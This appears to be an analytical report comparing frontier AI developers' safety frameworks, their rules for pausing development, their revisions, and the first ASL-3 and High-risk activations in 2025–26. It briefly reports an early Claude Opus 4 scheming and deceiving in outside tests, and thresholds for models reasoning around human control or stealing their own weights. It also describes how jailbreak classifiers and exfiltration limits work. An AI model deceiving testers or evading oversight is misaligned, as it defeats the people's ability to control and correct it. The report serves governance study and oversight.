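The date of the last change is harder to find than it should be. Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Leaving aside new commitments, 75 percent of the 306 material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu also found that readers relying on the developer's own account of a revision could not clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings.

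Zhu and several AI models coded the data behind these figures, with no second human coder, and a weaker commitment does not always mean a shorter stop. Still, an observer should compare the old and new texts rather than rely on the announcement. California requires developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the European Union's code of practice asks for a changelog, but neither requires a list of every commitment that changed.

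### Safeguards that nobody can build

In the example, S is only a few months away because the developer knows how to build the safeguards. At higher levels the developer may not know how, as Hubinger admitted about models that might be capable of a takeover. If inventing the safeguards takes ten years, S is month 130 and the conditional rule produces a stop of 120 months.

A terminal stop is the case where no S exists, so only a change of rule can end it.

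A developer can also end a conditional pause by changing the rule. If R is the date on which the developer rewrites the requirement so that it can continue, the stop ends on S or R, whichever comes first. Rewriting the rule in month 16 cuts the ten-year stop to six months. If the developer rewrites it in month 9, before the model reaches the threshold, no stop occurs.

Gan's model calculates how far developers must fall behind their full-speed schedule to keep the monthly risk of permanently losing control of AI under a set ceiling. The delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

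Suppose a rival would catch up in a year, so the developer will accept at most 12 months of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can stay within both the risk ceiling and the delay limit. A company that fears its rival then has a strong reason to give up the ceiling.

A pause of fixed length has the opposite weakness, because everyone knows when it will end but not how much it will improve safety. In one of Gan's examples, a slowdown that delays development by a year while safety research achieves nothing raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because the world spends longer with dangerous models.

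A regulator may also be tempted to change a rule once it becomes burdensome. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) looked for rules that give the best protection in the worst case and that a regulator would never have reason to replace later. The only such rule is a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. The result still holds when waiting also gives time to reduce the technology's harms. But it assumes that the regulator's interests differ from the firm's, so it gives little reason to trust a cap that a company sets for itself.

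### When waiting pays

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would wait for safety to catch up without a government forcing them. In their model, each firm develops at a speed between 0 and 1, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, less than 1. When the leading firm is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

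If the firms pause, their wait equals their distance above the threshold divided by g. Firms that are three months of full-speed work ahead of safety would wait six months if safety advances at half their top speed, and 30 months if it advances at a tenth of their top speed. The risk continues during the wait because the models they have already built are still dangerous.

In the equilibrium with restraint, evenly matched firms pause if they are only a little above the threshold. If they are far above it, they keep racing, because during a long wait they would lose too much growth and still be exposed to disaster. The profit motive can therefore support a short stop, but it discourages the long stops that a high level might require.

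The outcome also depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α measure how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If the effective rate of disaster from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level with safety will not keep pace with it permanently. If the rate is above (1 − g)α, always racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm could gain by slowing down. Between the two values, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects from the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety moves faster, at g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a smaller risk is enough to support restraint.

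Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain unless the risk is high. If firms see each other's internal models only after four months, and g is 0.5, a firm that secretly races can gain a lead equal to two months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten that four-month delay.

Delayed information is also a problem when a stop is permanent. In a separate model, Fudenberg and Koh (*Racing to Ruin*, 2026) find that if each firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster. If the firms trust each other too little, this is the only equilibrium.

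*Cooperating against Catastrophe* leaves out the defenders' main argument, that a level will make a developer build safeguards sooner. Its safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do.

### Observations that would tell the two sides apart

When safeguards are late, critics expect the developer to delay the declaration, lower the standard or rewrite the rule, while defenders expect it to speed up the safeguards or accept the stop.

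These observations would favour the critics:

- The developer loosens a threshold or standard shortly before one of its models would have reached it, especially if the safeguards were behind schedule.
- Internal tests pointed to the threshold months before the declaration, and staff or customers used the model in the meantime without the required safeguards.
- Outsiders soon break safeguards that the developer had judged adequate, and the model stays available without a repair.
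- A safeguard is late, and the developer uses an escape clause or grants itself an exception.
- The stop covers only an activity that the developer had no immediate plans to carry out.

These would favour the defenders:

- Budgets, hiring and engineering records show that the developer started building safeguards because a level was approaching, and did so earlier than similar companies without such a level.
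- A safeguard is late, and the developer halts at real cost, resuming only when it meets the standard it had published beforehand.
- Outside reviewers decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and have refused approval at least once.
- The developer applies the stronger safeguards while it is still unsure whether the model has crossed the threshold.

A developer might behave as defenders expect at one level and as critics expect at the next. A company that finishes a lower level's filters and security work on time has shown it will spend money on safety, but that is weak evidence that it would wait years for a safeguard nobody has invented.

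## Did the early frameworks contain a level at which work had to end?

None of the leading developers' early frameworks named a capability at which work had to end for good. Several required a halt to training at some level, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came close to an outright ban. But each halt would end once the developer had the right safeguards, or at least had written down what they should be.

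OpenAI published a revised *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The other early texts are Anthropic's policy (September 2023) and its rewrite (October 2024), Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024), and the frameworks from Meta and Amazon (both February 2025).

| Framework | Highest level | What it stops | What lifts the stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | ASL-3, with ASL-4 left undefined | Training, staff use and release | The next level's safeguards, once Anthropic has defined and built them | Senior staff; the board approves new levels |
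| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | ASL-3, with ASL-4 still undefined | Training of equally or more capable models, staff use and release | ASL-3 security for training; ASL-3 misuse protections, or an equivalent stopgap, for use | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, beta (2023) | Critical | Release above Medium risk, further development above High risk | Safeguards that bring the remaining risk back under the limit | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can overrule |
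| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Critical | Further development | A written standard for Critical safeguards, and safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can overrule |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 (2024) | Critical capability levels | Development or release, unless other precautions take the place of a hold | Security and misuse protections suited to the level | Three internal councils, as named in the 2025 version |
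| Meta (2025) | Critical | Development | Safeguards that bring the risk down | A leadership team |
| Amazon (2025) | Critical capability threshold | Public release | Appropriate safeguards | Senior leadership |

### Thresholds that call for an upgrade

Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that a capability threshold "tells us when we need to upgrade our protections". It paired its thresholds with safeguards that it believed it could achieve with enough investment and planning.

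If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would first look for a stopgap that gave the same level of assurance. For example, Anthropic might block some of the model's answers, switch to a weaker model for dangerous subjects, or move the weights to an isolated network. Among the stopgaps that were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed least for customers. If no stopgap worked, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It expected that it would rarely have to do either.

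Meanwhile, Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater capability. This pause would end once ASL-3 security was in place, even if the protections against misuse were unfinished. Deleting the weights would therefore not have ended the work permanently either, because Anthropic could then train an equally capable replacement.

The Anthropic rule most likely to cause a long stop set a threshold for AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or by speeding up AI progress enough to fit two years' worth into one. Anthropic expected to require security against hostile states and a strong case that addressed the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. In 2023, Anthropic had called affirmative evidence of a model's safety "generally not possible today". If that was still true when a model crossed the threshold,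 a strict version of the rule could have stopped the company for years. But the only firm requirement was ASL-3 security. Anthropic would settle the rest when its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon

Google DeepMind's first framework dealt with the case where a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. The company would either put further development or deployment on hold or take other steps, such as designing more precise warning tests, so a hold was never compulsory.

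A later version of the framework added levels for instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out how to get around human control. Google DeepMind had no safeguard for the highest of these levels and said it was "actively researching approaches". This admission did not in itself commit the company to stop work, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found it unclear whether the company had to finish the research before a model reached that level.

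Meta made a firmer promise. According to the same study, it clearly committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, and at the Critical level it would limit access to a few experts. But a model counted as Critical only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the threats on Meta's list, such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected company network. If another available model could already do this, Meta's model might not meet the definition, however dangerous it was.

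Amazon's framework required the company to stop only public release. Testers had to report any model that passed a critical threshold to the senior vice-president for the team that built it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers.

### OpenAI's limit on further development

OpenAI's 2023 framework is the strongest evidence that an early framework contained a stopping level. It graded each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous action, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

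OpenAI gave a model two grades in each area. The pre-mitigation grade described the model at its most dangerous, with no safeguards and extra training for the harmful task. The post-mitigation grade described the risk that remained after OpenAI had added safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation grade was Medium or below, and only a model with "a post-mitigation score of 'high' or below" could "be developed further".

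If a model was still rated Critical after safeguards, OpenAI had to stop improving it, even if it had no plans to release it. The one exception was work that made the model safer.

The bar for Critical was high. A model would reach it if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest, do AI research entirely on its own, or, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in any software project and write working attacks on them. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz was pleased with much of the document, but the Critical thresholds seemed too high to him. He warned that "all could be lost" if OpenAI got them wrong.

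The rule limited the risk that remained after safeguards, but it did not limit capability itself. OpenAI could keep training a model with Critical abilities if safeguards brought the remaining risk down to High. To set a level at which work had to end, OpenAI would have had to apply the same limit to the pre-mitigation grade, which safeguards cannot lower because it measures the model without them.

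OpenAI illustrated the rule with an imagined case:

1. Staff discover a much better way of prompting models. They now forecast that a model in training will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months.
2. The chief executive accepts the forecast, and OpenAI stops training the model.
3. An internal body called the Safety Advisory Group proposes safeguards, and the chief executive approves them.
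4. Monthly tests show that the remaining risk is High, and an outside audit confirms this if OpenAI can find qualified auditors.
5. OpenAI goes on with the training that will make the model Critical.

The rule works as OpenAI intended, and the company ends up with a model that has Critical abilities.

OpenAI planned to measure the remaining risk by running its dangerous-capability tests again on the protected model. This can understate the risk, because a model that refuses the testers' questions may still answer someone who finds a better way around its safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI called the method "flawed" and decided to assess each safeguard separately.

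Better security could also mean that a model no longer met part of a threshold it had once met. One sign of Critical autonomy was that a model could steal its own weights "under current prevailing security". A model that could do this in March would no longer meet that criterion in June if OpenAI had tightened its security enough.

But the rule was stricter in two ways than it first appears. It applied as soon as OpenAI forecast that a model would become Critical, even before any test had failed. OpenAI also said it needed dependable evidence that such a model would not begin a catastrophic task unless explicitly told to. Researchers had no good way to establish what a model would choose to do, as Hubinger had admitted that autumn. If OpenAI had held itself to this condition, the halt could have been very long.

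The chief executive, or someone the chief executive named, could decide without the Safety Advisory Group, but the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI described pausing as a last resort that might be necessary, and wanted the group to recommend the safe measures that would least disrupt the company. It also planned drills at least once a year, partly to test whether its emergency plans would withstand business pressure.

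The beta used new vocabulary, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes it as structurally similar to the outline METR had published three months earlier.

### The 2025 revision

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium grades and redefined the other two for three areas.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help |
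| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on such targets given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
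| What OpenAI must do | Protect the weights; in biology and cybersecurity, also guard against misuse before release | "Halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

A model rated High in cybersecurity also needed protections against its own misaligned behaviour before OpenAI's staff could use it on a large scale. None of the High rules required OpenAI to stop development.

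The revised framework required OpenAI to write a standard for safeguards on Critical models and then meet it. The Critical rule halted development only until OpenAI had "specified" its safeguards, which it could do by writing a document. By itself, that would be weaker than the 2023 rule, under which the remaining risk had to fall to High before development could continue. But another passage also required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model was in development. OpenAI's leadership would decide whether the company had met the standard, and was free to accept whatever risk remained.

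OpenAI had not yet written that standard. Its list of security controls and its examples of other safeguards applied to High models. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. If it filled the gap in time, the halt would never take effect.

The revision also changed which abilities could cause a halt, mostly by removing some. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it thought many of the dangers needed society-wide solutions. In 2023, a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild had counted as Critical. OpenAI now moved this ability to a list for further research because it considered the threat too poorly understood for a formal threshold. In biology, enabling anyone to make a known weapon was no longer a separate criterion for Critical.

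The threshold for AI research probably rose as well. In 2023, OpenAI's example of fully autonomous research was a model that found and confirmed a way to double computing efficiency. By 2025, a model had to be a superhuman researcher or make the whole company's progress five times as fast. The cybersecurity threshold fell, since a model no longer had to find flaws in all software to count as Critical.

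### Exceptions for what rivals do

Several developers also reserved the right to lower their requirements if rivals were less careful. METR had suggested in 2023 that frameworks include such an exception as a last resort.

Anthropic's first version of the exception applied only in extreme emergencies where AI was useful for defending against the threat, and Anthropic would make its reasons for using it public as far as possible. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out ordinary competition as an excuse. It wrote that it was not acceptable for its own models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models might, and that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

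Thirteen months later, Anthropic wrote nearly the opposite in another footnote. It might now lower its required safeguards if another leading developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic no longer had to consult a government first, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to act. The change log for this version, which lists the changes Anthropic considered most notable, omits this one.

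OpenAI had no such exception in 2023 and added one in 2025. It could adjust its safeguards if a rival developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI set more conditions than Anthropic had:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has already done this.
- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must announce the change publicly.
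- Its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's, and it must share information that supports this claim.

Anthropic's clause allowed it to lower its safeguards on the basis of a forecast alone, and set no limit on how far. OpenAI's clause could still shorten a halt, because it covered Critical models too and a lower standard is easier to meet.

Google DeepMind also added an exception in version 3.0 of its framework, in September 2025. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company could justify releasing a model by showing that it added little risk beyond what competitors' models already posed. Meta had little need for such an exception because its definition of Critical already depended on what other models could do.

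Each use of such a clause can justify another. If one company releases a model with weak filters, a second can weaken its own to just above that level, and a third can then cite both. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued in favor of flexibility, saying that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage against less careful ones. That may be true, but adjustable thresholds weaken the promise to halt most when competition is strong.

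### How firmly companies promised to halt

The same study, first published in December 2025, is the most systematic comparison of these promises. It was written by staff at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, including Siméon Campos, who wrote the long critique of 2023. SaferAI also helped write the framework of one company it graded, G42 of Abu Dhabi.

One of the study's 65 criteria was whether a company had a policy to put development on hold "until sufficient controls are implemented" if it could not achieve the required safeguards. The grades run from 0 to 100 percent.

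| Score | Meaning | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No mention | Cohere |
| 10% | Minimal reference | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 25% | Partial coverage, few details | Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| 50% | Decent coverage, important gaps | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| 75%, 90% or 100% | Substantial to exemplary coverage | None |

Anthropic was graded on the May 2025 version of its framework. It got credit for promising to pause the training of more capable models, but lost marks for promising only to "act promptly" to reduce the risk from a model already in use. OpenAI lost marks because its framework did not address withdrawing a released model.

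The scores are rough. xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system, yet it got the same score as OpenAI, which said it would halt. This is hard to explain, since by the study's own account discretionary wording should score lower. Google DeepMind's 10 percent is for version 3.0 and is weak evidence about its first framework. The scores also reflect only what companies wrote, so a company that would stop could score below one that would not.

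The criterion counts for about 3 percent of a company's overall score. A company with half marks on it could delete its promise to halt and lose less than two points out of 100. More importantly, a company could get full marks without a terminal stop, because even these critics asked only for a hold that ends when the safeguards are good enough.

The revisions the study tracked did not add a level at which work had to end either. In August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework removed the company's promise to pause unilaterally.

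New laws may make companies more reluctant to set a level at which work must end. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. A company that promised to end all work at a given capability would give the state an unusually clear commitment to enforce, and would risk much more than one that wrote that it "may consider" a pause.

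## What happened when models first reached levels that required stronger safeguards?

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never before applied to a model. OpenAI gave a model its first High rating eight weeks later, and two weeks after that Google DeepMind released a model with extra precautions against chemical and biological weapons. Each company had lost confidence that its model was safely under the threshold, though none had established that its model was over it. Each turned on safeguards it had been preparing for months and put the model on sale, and none announced a pause in training.

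### Why Anthropic moved up to ASL-3

A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under ASL-2 because the model was far enough below this threshold. But the model did somewhat better than earlier ones on proxy tasks for biological weapons work, and Anthropic expected its successors to be near the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to protect its next top model at ASL-3 whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and it expected the first version to need debugging.

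Opus 4 was clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet at some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tested it said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", as Lovely (2025) reports in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day, improved less and stayed at ASL-2.

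Anthropic still did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It didn't need to, because since October 2024 its policy had required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show that the model was comfortably below it. This partly answers Campos and Wasil's 2023 complaint that companies would carry on until somebody proved danger, because at this threshold the company had to prove safety. But if it couldn't, it only had to add safeguards before selling the model.

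Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a well-funded randomised trial. Anthropic explained that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time the results arrive. If it had waited for proof, its models would have gone those nine months without the stronger protection.

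### The filters on Claude Opus 4

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what the user types and what Opus 4 writes and block the exchange if it looks like help with a biological weapon. To build them, Anthropic sorted possible uses of its models into three groups: forbidden, clearly acceptable, and acceptable in principle but close to dangerous ones. It then generated artificial conversations for each group and trained the classifiers on them.

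The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences on almost any question. Building a weapon takes many steps over a long period, and Anthropic's advisers thought a model would add most to the danger by helping with all of them. Someone who tricks the model into a single answer gains little. For the same reason, Anthropic was not trying to block isolated facts such as the chemical formula for sarin, although the classifiers often do.

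Besides the classifiers, Anthropic uses monitoring systems that are more accurate but too slow to step in during a conversation, so they check it afterwards. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. When someone finds one, staff generate many variations on it and retrain the classifiers to recognise them, aiming to do so within days or weeks. Vetted customers with a legitimate need, such as biology research, can apply for exemptions.

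At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Testers had already found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, which Anthropic said it could fix. The standard required tests showing that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, but Anthropic did not specify how many hours testers should spend, how much access they should have or what counted as a pass. The company's own leaders decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

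Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, found that an early version of Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it. This advice was the most direct outside call to hold back the model, but it did not affect the move to ASL-3, which depended on weapons risks. One reader of Lovely's article thought it strange that Anthropic did not then hire Apollo to test the final version.

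### Keeping the weights from thieves

The filters are useless if someone steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. One of them, which Anthropic regarded as unusual and experimental, limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, this makes them slow to steal. If they filled a terabyte and an intruder could send out only 10 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, the theft would take 100 days, giving the security team a long time to notice. In May 2025 the real limits were preliminary, and Anthropic hoped to lower them over time until theft became very difficult.

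Other controls are more conventional. An employee who needs the model weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access then expires. Company laptops run only approved software. Changes to sensitive code need extra review, and Claude helps with some of it.

Anthropic had predicted in its policy that ASL-3 would require 5 to 10 percent of its staff to work on security or closely related jobs. When the company activated ASL-3, the figure was 5.2 percent. The company also listed work it still had to do, including reducing the number of exceptions to its own controls.

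### The rule that changed eight days earlier

*Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the ASL-3 announcement to 22 May. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had taken effect on 14 May. Its one notable change narrowed the protection ASL-3 required against theft by insiders.

| | Version 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Version 2.2, 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised protection | Against "most insider risk" | Against "basic insider risk" |
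| Insiders the standard left out | Highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state | Anyone working for a state, and anyone who has or can request access to systems that process the weights |
| Insiders still covered | Nearly all | Those who cannot get such access |

Both versions also required protection against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and broad, untargeted hacking by states.

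Anthropic explained in the change log that the danger at this weapons threshold came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. Anthropic's requirements for a model that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher also included ASL-3 security. In that case, the company was more worried that the model would sabotage its work from inside than that someone would steal the model.

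Critics found this unconvincing. A thief might want the model for its commercial value, and the weights could then spread to people who wanted weapons. A stolen model that could do AI research might help a less careful developer catch up. Criminals also often break in through an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own engineers from copying the weights may not be able to stop a gang that has hijacked an engineer's computer. Outsiders also couldn't tell how many employees the new wording covered.

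The timing also raised the question of whether Anthropic had followed its own policy, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic reached that point with Opus 4 before it relaxed the standard on 14 May, it needed security that met the older, stricter standard or an equally good stopgap. If it had either, it is hard to see why it changed the standard just then. If it reached that point only after 14 May, it made the decision at most eight days before launch.

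The change may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or it might have been making a clarification that happened to come late. Version 2.2 still described every Anthropic model as ASL-2, which suggests that the decision on Opus 4 came later, but that sentence had been in the policy since October and may just have been carried over. The main critic of the change objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check, and did not think that somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was very dangerous in itself.

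The new wording also proved hard to interpret. The policy promised protection against corporate spies, but Claude runs in data centres belonging to other large technology companies. Habryka later asked whether Anthropic was protected against a theft ordered by an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. He thought such a theft unlikely, and estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year.

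Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, replied that version 2.2 put this threat out of scope because people with that kind of access were insiders. Habryka had taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated Anthropic's reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked would have guessed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He had assumed the exclusion meant people authorised to access the weights, and after asking around he was still not sure why the policy referred to access to "systems" instead. He promised to push for clearer wording.

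### What became of the ASL-4 promise

In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. The detailed commitment was to describe the capabilities that would make a model ASL-4 and to design tests that would give early warning of them. Anthropic offered only a rough sketch of the safeguards, and expected the security measures to take several years of planning. People have since remembered the commitment more broadly, as a promise to write the whole level, including the safeguards.

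The promise then weakened in stages. In October 2024, Anthropic was still working on the ASL-4 thresholds. In March 2025, 52 days before the launch of Opus 4, it added two, one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. For the first, it said it expected to require ASL-4 protections and would describe them in a future update. For the second, it said the minimum would be security against theft by states.

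The same version dropped the promise to prepare the next level's tests in advance. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, so defining whole levels ahead of time added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds each time it moved to stronger safeguards.

When Opus 4 came out, Anthropic had kept part of the promise. It had set the capability thresholds but had not written the safeguards. The policy also lacked the warning tests, although the company must have done some testing of this kind, since it said it had ruled out Opus 4 needing ASL-4.

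When Lovely asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the later revisions. After he published his article, the company added that its current policy did define thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely complained that the main page listing past versions did not mention the dropped promise. A marked-up document linked from that page did mention it, as did the change log inside the policy, so the company had not hidden the change, but a reader had to look for it.

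In 2023, Wasil feared that Anthropic could keep this promise just by publishing a post. Anthropic did not publish even a minimal version of the safeguards. In February 2026, it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined". It said it could have written ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Without a written standard, nobody could tell whether Anthropic's safeguards for the next level were early, late or impossible to build, and this mattered for the argument about stopping.

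### What Karnofsky thought the level achieved

Karnofsky gives the best inside account of what ASL-3 changed. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy and led its 2026 rewrite, so he had reason both to criticize the old version and to defend his employer.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like its safety framework. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the framework created pressure for them. He gives equal credit to the way the framework coordinated the company. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the live product and keep running costs low. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies to run the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities and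 their own views on what was dangerous. A public target backed by leadership gave them a reason to cooperate.

The timing fits Karnofsky's account, since Anthropic said in late 2023, a year and a half before Opus 4, that several of its teams had already had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of finishing the ASL-3 measures in time. Publishing its case for the safeguards also helped. According to Karnofsky, when staff later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. He is less sure that the effort was worthwhile, because people might have spent the same time reducing a greater risk.

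He calls the results on security mixed. To meet the level, Anthropic built up its security team, which he thinks was good, and put a lot of work into limiting outgoing data, which he considers a reasonable bet. But he worries that focusing on protecting the model weights drew attention away from duller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it required making even skilled employees with authorised access unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others thought the standard did not cover such people, and he says the company would probably have met that weaker requirement even without the limits on outgoing data.

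If the first group was right, Anthropic was not going to meet its own standard on time, and the policy called for a stopgap or a halt. The security half of ASL-3 demanded rather little if the second group was right. Version 2.2 settled the matter in favour of the second group, but the wording of version 2.1 fits the first group's reading better. Version 2.1 excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, so the exclusion did not cover an engineer who decided to steal the weights for money.

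### OpenAI's first High ratings

OpenAI also gave public warnings before its first High rating. In February 2025 it said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June it said it expected upcoming models to reach High. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry.

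OpenAI's reasoning was close to Anthropic's. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but applied the rating as a precaution. Its safeguards were also similar. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checked whether the answer was dangerous. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, banned users who kept making them, and paid outsiders to find jailbreaks.

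OpenAI had also changed its rules about three months earlier, when its revised framework replaced the old Medium limit on releases. The change made High a level at which OpenAI expected to sell models, though it didn't clearly loosen the rules, since the old grade already took safeguards into account.

OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. Again it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It monitored use, sent suspicious requests to an older model and gave vetted security professionals fuller access. OpenAI released the model to customers in its own coding products at once and delayed only access through its programming interface, which lets other companies build the model into their software. The delay lasted weeks, while OpenAI worked out how to provide this access safely.

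The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with this release, saying the model lacked the required protections against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous. As with Anthropic's insiders, OpenAI interpreted an unclear requirement in the way that allowed the release.

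### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind sets an early-warning threshold below each of its critical capability levels, so its first cases were alerts rather than declarations that a model had reached a critical level. In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. The company kept the model on the market, but it tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards because it thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months.

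Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning before it answers, came closer to being held back. Google announced it on 20 May 2025 but gave it only to trusted testers at first, saying it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and expert advice. Subscribers got it on 1 August, a little over ten weeks later. By then Google DeepMind had judged that the model had enough knowledge to pass the early-warning threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had added safeguards as a precaution.

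This is the clearest delay in any of these cases, but it is hard to say how much of it the framework caused. No rule had forced Google to wait. The company kept improving Deep Think over the summer and might not have been ready to sell it in May anyway.

| Model | Date of release | Why the developer acted | Delay to release | Announced pause in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Could not rule out the weapons threshold | None announced | None |
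| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Precaution, High in biology and chemistry | None announced | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Passed an early-warning mark for weapons | About ten weeks, partly for safety evaluations | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Could not rule out High in cybersecurity | Weeks, for the programming interface only | None |

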